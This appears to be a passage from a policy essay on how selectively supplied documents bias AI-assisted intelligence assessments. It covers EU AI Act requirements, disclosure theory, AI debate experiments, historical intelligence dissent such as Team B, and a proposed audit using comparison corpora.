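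Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, that the memorandum brings testing in-house and leaves accountability with agency leaders and commanders. He wants Congress to put the memorandum's main elements into law and fund independent evaluation. A law could also require an exclusion log and name its custodian, which would make both harder for a later president to remove.

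### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has stricter data rules for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include some used by police. The amended text of *Article 10*, published by the European Commission, requires developers to manage where their data comes from, look for relevant gaps and use sufficiently representative datasets. These duties cover data for training, validating and testing a system, not the documents that someone gives it later.

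The European Commission's *Article 26* comes closer to the ministry's problem. It requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system and controls its input data to ensure that the data are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The act's definition of input data includes data that a system acquires directly, so it appears to cover passages that search software fetches. A selection of twelve alarming reports out of sixty might well fail this test. But the article doesn't require a record of the other forty-eight, and without one a regulator would struggle to prove the failure.

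*Article 12* of the act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya gives detailed requirements for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition from a distance. Their logs must record which database was searched and the input data that led to a match. They need not include inputs that matched nobody, so the law does not require a complete search log even for these systems.

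Most of these duties are not yet in force. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment effective 27 July postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement. The logging requirement for those systems now starts on 2 December 2027.

The act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private contractor operates them. A European defence ministry could therefore use the system from the invented case without meeting any of these requirements. If a police force later used the same system for criminal investigations, the act would cover that use.

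## Having other people select the evidence

An auditor who samples the excluded documents can show that a selection was lopsided, but often only after the minister has acted on the resulting assessment. The ministry could instead have other people choose documents before the model writes anything. Organisations that doubt an assessment often take the easier step of asking a second analyst to read the same reports or running them through a second model.

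### Why a second reader adds little

Condorcet's jury theorem seems to be a reason to add readers. If each juror is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that errors are not independent when everyone sees the same evidence. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, that hair can mislead every juror. In their model, extra jurors only bring the majority closer to what an ideal reader would conclude from that evidence. The chance of a correct verdict therefore approaches but never exceeds the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

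As an invented example, suppose the ministry's files would lead an ideal reader to the truth 80% of the time, and each analyst reaches the ideal reader's conclusion 70% of the time. Each analyst is then right 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), including the times when an analyst misreads misleading evidence and is right by luck. A majority of eleven analysts is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of a thousand is right 80% of the time. If each analyst instead had separate evidence and was still right 62% of the time, a majority of only 101 would be right about 99% of the time.

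Copies of one AI model can add even less to each other's analysis, because they share their training as well as their documents. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat play a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, and discuss whether supplied evidence supported a claim. Their second round of arguments mostly repeated the first. Ji also rewrote the three roles, but the answers to 49 of 120 test items were wrong under every version.

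A second reading can still catch mistakes of interpretation. Xu's judges sometimes gave a one-sided verdict on evidence that the dataset labelled as conflicting. When Xu showed two of them the same evidence in a new session and asked whether it supported both sides, they answered yes in about two thirds of those cases. The second reading is worth the few seconds of computing time it takes, but neither judge could have found a document that nobody had supplied.

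### What opposed selectors can achieve

A second selector can include a report that the first left out. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 why this works best when the two selectors want different decisions. The argument that a single selector will disclose everything depends on the reader being suspicious of omissions. With two opposed selectors, even a reader who takes everything at face value can reach the decision that all the evidence supports.

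If the reader is about to make a wrong decision because some evidence is missing, a sender who has that evidence and prefers the right decision will disclose it. A misleading record therefore can't last if someone has both a reason and the means to correct it.

Suppose a pool of twenty reports like those in the earlier example has fourteen for the claim and six against, and two opposing advocates each show a reader all the reports that favor their side. A naive reader cancels six reports from each side, multiplies the remaining eight ratios of 1.5 to get 25.6, and reaches a probability of 0.96. Someone who read the whole file would reach the same figure.

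This depends on several conditions that an ordinary ministry would not meet. Both advocates must be able to see all the evidence and prove what it contains, so adding a second team that could search only the officials' twelve reports would not help. For every wrong decision, at least one advocate must prefer the right one, and this condition fails if both teams expect an attack. The reader must also be able to take in all the evidence. If each team may submit only five reports, the naive reader sees five on each side and answers 0.5, whether the pool holds fourteen for the claim or fourteen against.

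Later papers relax some of these conditions and get less encouraging results. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) lets the senders hold different evidence, or none. If disclosure is free, each sender reveals exactly what it would have revealed alone, so adding a second sender gives the reader that sender's evidence but no more of the first's. If disclosure is costly, each sender reveals less than it would alone, and the reader can be worse off with two senders than with one, even when their interests are opposed. If concealment is costly instead, each sender reveals more than it would alone, which helps the reader.

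Disclosing a report takes work in an intelligence service, because somebody has to clear it and protect its source. An exclusion log could help by making it more embarrassing to leave a report out.

In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) consider senders who can also misstate the facts, but who lose more the bigger the lie. In the outcomes they select for comparison, adding a source with the opposite bias helps the reader if that source would lose enough by misreporting. Otherwise it may add distortions of its own. A ministry's second team should therefore have to meet the same sourcing rules as the first.

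### Equal space for each side can mislead

A natural way to run such a contest is to give each team the same number of pages. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) shows how this can go wrong when the reader averages what is visible without considering what is missing.

In their example, each report is either a 9 or a 4. One in five is a 9, so the true average is 5. Suppose two teams each hold fifty reports, ten 9s and forty 4s. One team wants a high average and the other a low one. If each shows the ten reports that best support its side, the reader sees ten 9s and ten 4s and concludes that the average is 6.5.

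Cao and Sun's solution is to assign every report a slot in advance and leave the slot empty if the report's owner withholds it. The first team then shows its ten 9s and the second its forty 4s, so the fifty visible reports give the correct average, (10 × 9 + 40 × 4) ÷ 50 = 5. Both teams had the same opportunity to show reports, but the first team had fewer 9s to show than the second had 4s, so the 9s influenced the average less. If the teams could give their unused space to their favourite reports, the average would return to 6.5.

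The retrieval quota that Yang and colleagues tested has the same flaw, because it equalises what the reader sees but not what each side had the chance to show.

Their result holds for large pools in which both teams draw on the same kind of evidence. If one team's favourable reports tend to be more extreme, that team should get less than half the space. Even when the decision is right, the reader still lacks the omitted reports, and the answer is less precise than one based on the full file. Answers to the ministry's question are also harder to average than a column of numbers. The practical lesson is probably to use a list of slots, which requires someone to write down what evidence exists before the teams start arguing.

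### Debate before a judge who cannot see the text

AI researchers have tested opposed selection for a different purpose, to learn how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In one proposal, two systems argue and a person judges. Researchers usually compare this with "consultancy", in which one system argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues published the best-known early result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of a language model read a long passage, usually fiction, and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the passage and saw only the models' arguments, along with quotations that software had checked against the text. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. AI judges answered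 76% correctly after a debate and 48% without help. Consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, helped less than debate.

Like those judges, the minister sees only what someone else has chosen to quote from the file. But both debaters had the whole passage, whereas the ministry's system has only twelve reports, so two copies of it could argue about the tanks at length without either mentioning harvest leave.

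Later work supports debate mainly when the debaters have evidence that the judge can't see. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which debate beat direct answering when the debaters could see an article hidden from the judge, but results on other tasks were mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate beat consultancy for all five types of judge it tested, by up to 19 percentage points.

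The largest recent test with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had no hidden text. Non-experts chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, but showed no real change among those who had a single adviser (51.3% to 48.8%).

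That gives hope that evidence can overcome a prior, but the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two groups also started from different levels, which makes them harder to compare.

Debate did not reliably help AI judges. When the judges were not told to adopt a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant. A ministry that has one AI system judge a debate between two others therefore cannot assume the debate will make the verdict more accurate.

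Whether the two sides answer each other also seems to matter. In a preliminary test on programming problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gave the judge two advisers who never saw each other's work. Adding the second adviser made no detectable difference with one pair of models and made the judge worse with the other. Programming problems have no hidden file, so the result is weak evidence about finding missing reports. But it suggests that a minister who receives two separate one-sided assessments may need someone to work out where they disagree and why.

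### Dissent inside government

Governments had tried most of these ideas before anyone tested them on language models. The best-known American dissenter on Iraq was the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR). In the 2002 estimate, it correctly judged that the evidence did not "add up to a compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. It also rightly called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

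But INR did not dissent on chemical or biological weapons. It has no spies or satellites of its own and reads much the same reports as other agencies. On the aluminium tubes, it relied on the Energy Department's engineers, who knew things that the CIA's analysts had missed or discounted. On biological weapons, it relied on Curveball, as the other agencies did. This fits the idea that INR did better where it had a separate source of expertise, though a cautious office culture could also explain some of its record.

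The estimate at least printed the dissent. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) supports that practice by proving that a judge who sees only what the debaters agree on can never do better than one who sees everything they said, and does worse whenever the disagreements contain information about the truth.

Printing both views doesn't settle an argument, though. Warner recounts that from 1965 to 1970, CIA economists insisted that Cambodia's ruler would not let North Vietnam ship arms through the port of Sihanoukville, while analysts elsewhere believed he would. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, recalled that officials who wanted to attack bases in Cambodia stressed the port's importance and those who didn't played it down. A later CIA history found that some of the agency's analysts had been determined not to give the military an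 excuse to widen the war.

The two sides had opposite preferences, as Milgrom and Roberts require, but for years neither had proof. The dispute ended only in 1970, when the Cambodian officers who had overthrown the ruler showed the Americans evidence of the shipments, which proved the CIA wrong.

#### Devil's advocates and dissent channels

When nobody in an organisation disagrees with the prevailing view, the organisation can order someone to argue against it. Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to do this after the 1973 war took it by surprise. The unit still existed on 7 October 2023, when Hamas's attack surprised Israel again. Having such a unit therefore doesn't guarantee that an organisation will avoid surprise, though one failure doesn't show that the unit was useless, since its successes would attract less notice.

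Colleagues can easily discount someone whose job is to disagree. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that a person who sincerely held a minority view did more to improve a group's thinking than any of three versions of a role-played devil's advocate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuade judges more when they argue for the position they already favour, so a model told to argue against an attack also may make a weaker case than the evidence supports. A devil's advocate who works from the official file is also limited to the same documents as everyone else, so the role would be more useful if it came with the right to search everything the officials could have used.

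Dissent channels work differently because they let staff bypass managers who might soften their views. The State Department created one in 1971, during the Vietnam War, and its rules forbid reprisals. In July 2021 about two dozen diplomats at the Kabul embassy used it to warn Washington that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. Kabul fell a month later, on 15 August, before the withdrawal was complete. The channel depends on people being willing to sign, and the officials who told Reuters in 2026 that analysts feared retaliation spoke anonymously.

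#### Team B

The most ambitious American attempt came in 1976. Critics had complained for years that the CIA underestimated the Soviet Union, and its estimates of Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s had indeed been too low. CIA director George H. W. Bush agreed to let panels of outsiders examine the same secret material as the agency's own analysts. The panel on Soviet strategic aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

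Team B's own report says its members were "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies did. The organisers had not looked for a range of opinion, and the team unsurprisingly reached a more sombre conclusion. It suggested that the Soviet Union could have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it actually had about 235. When the team found no sign that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that the navy might already have deployed one. CIA analysts later made the same mistake about Iraq's mobile weapons plants.

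A 1989 CIA review found that the agency's own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had substantially overstated how fast Soviet forces would modernise. On that question, Team B pushed an estimate that was already too high further upward. Team B's defenders say that it forced the CIA to examine its assumptions about Soviet intentions, which is a fair aim for an outside panel.

Officials chose the challengers for their known views, which is input selection applied to people. They appointed no Team C that thought the CIA was too alarmist, which would have made the exercise more like the contest Milgrom and Roberts describe. Douglas Feith's office was similarly one-sided in 2002, when it challenged the CIA only for seeing too few links between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

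Carro and colleagues found a related danger in panels of similar judges. Members who began in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than members of a wrong minority corrected theirs, while the opposite was true in diverse panels.

### A test for AI systems

An AI system can start each session afresh, so an auditor can measure how much the choice of documents mattered. The auditor uses a comparison corpus, which is a second set of documents on the same question, chosen by people independent of those who chose the first.

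Take the earlier audit example, in which officials supplied 200 of 2,000 relevant documents. The test would go like this:

1. The auditor writes the question in neutral words, asks for a probability, and fixes the model version, instructions and search settings.
2. The system answers twenty times from the officials' 200 documents, in a new session each time. This shows how much its answer varies when nothing has changed.
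3. A separate team chooses its own 200 from the same 2,000, without seeing the officials' choice or the system's answer. At least some of its members should doubt that an attack is coming.
4. A computer draws 99 random samples of 200 from the full list.
5. The system answers the same question from the comparison corpus, again twenty times, and once from each random sample.
6. The auditor reports every result, along with how many documents the two teams both chose.

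An invented result might look like this:

| Documents supplied | Average probability of an attack | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| The officials' 200 | 0.85 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| The comparison corpus | 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.56 |
| 99 random samples | 0.47 | 0.36 to 0.58 |

The officials' documents moved the answer 38 percentage points from the random average, far more than the system's ordinary variation. The odds rose from 0.89 to 5.67, so the choice of documents had as much effect as a new piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6.4. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a randomly drawn set would have had only a 1 in 100 chance of producing the highest answer of the hundred.

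The 0.47 probability could still be wrong, because a random sample includes duplicates, rumours and irrelevant pages that the officials may have left out for good reasons. The auditor can check this with the blind grading used in the earlier audit. If the officials' documents are no more reliable than the comparison team's, the case for 0.85 is weak.

Other patterns would need other explanations. If both teams' documents gave 0.85 and the random samples 0.47, then either the good reports do point to an attack or the two teams share an expectation. If the comparison corpus gave 0.15, the second team might be the one with the slant, as Team B was. If all three gave 0.85, the officials' choice made little difference, but the whole collection could still be one-sided because analysts were afraid to write certain reports. The second team could check for this by adding documents from outside the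 ministry's list, such as the agricultural attaché's report, and running its corpus again.

If the auditor used one model throughout, any general tendency of the model to exaggerate threats would affect all three answers, so the differences between them would still be evidence about the documents. But the auditor could not trust the level of threat reported in any of the answers, and should repeat the test with a model from another company.

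The closest published tests are the retrieval experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, but those researchers built the collections themselves. It is unclear whether any ministry or intelligence agency has published the result of such a test on documents its own staff selected. An agency would have good reasons to keep the question and the documents secret, but it could publish the size of the shift without revealing either.
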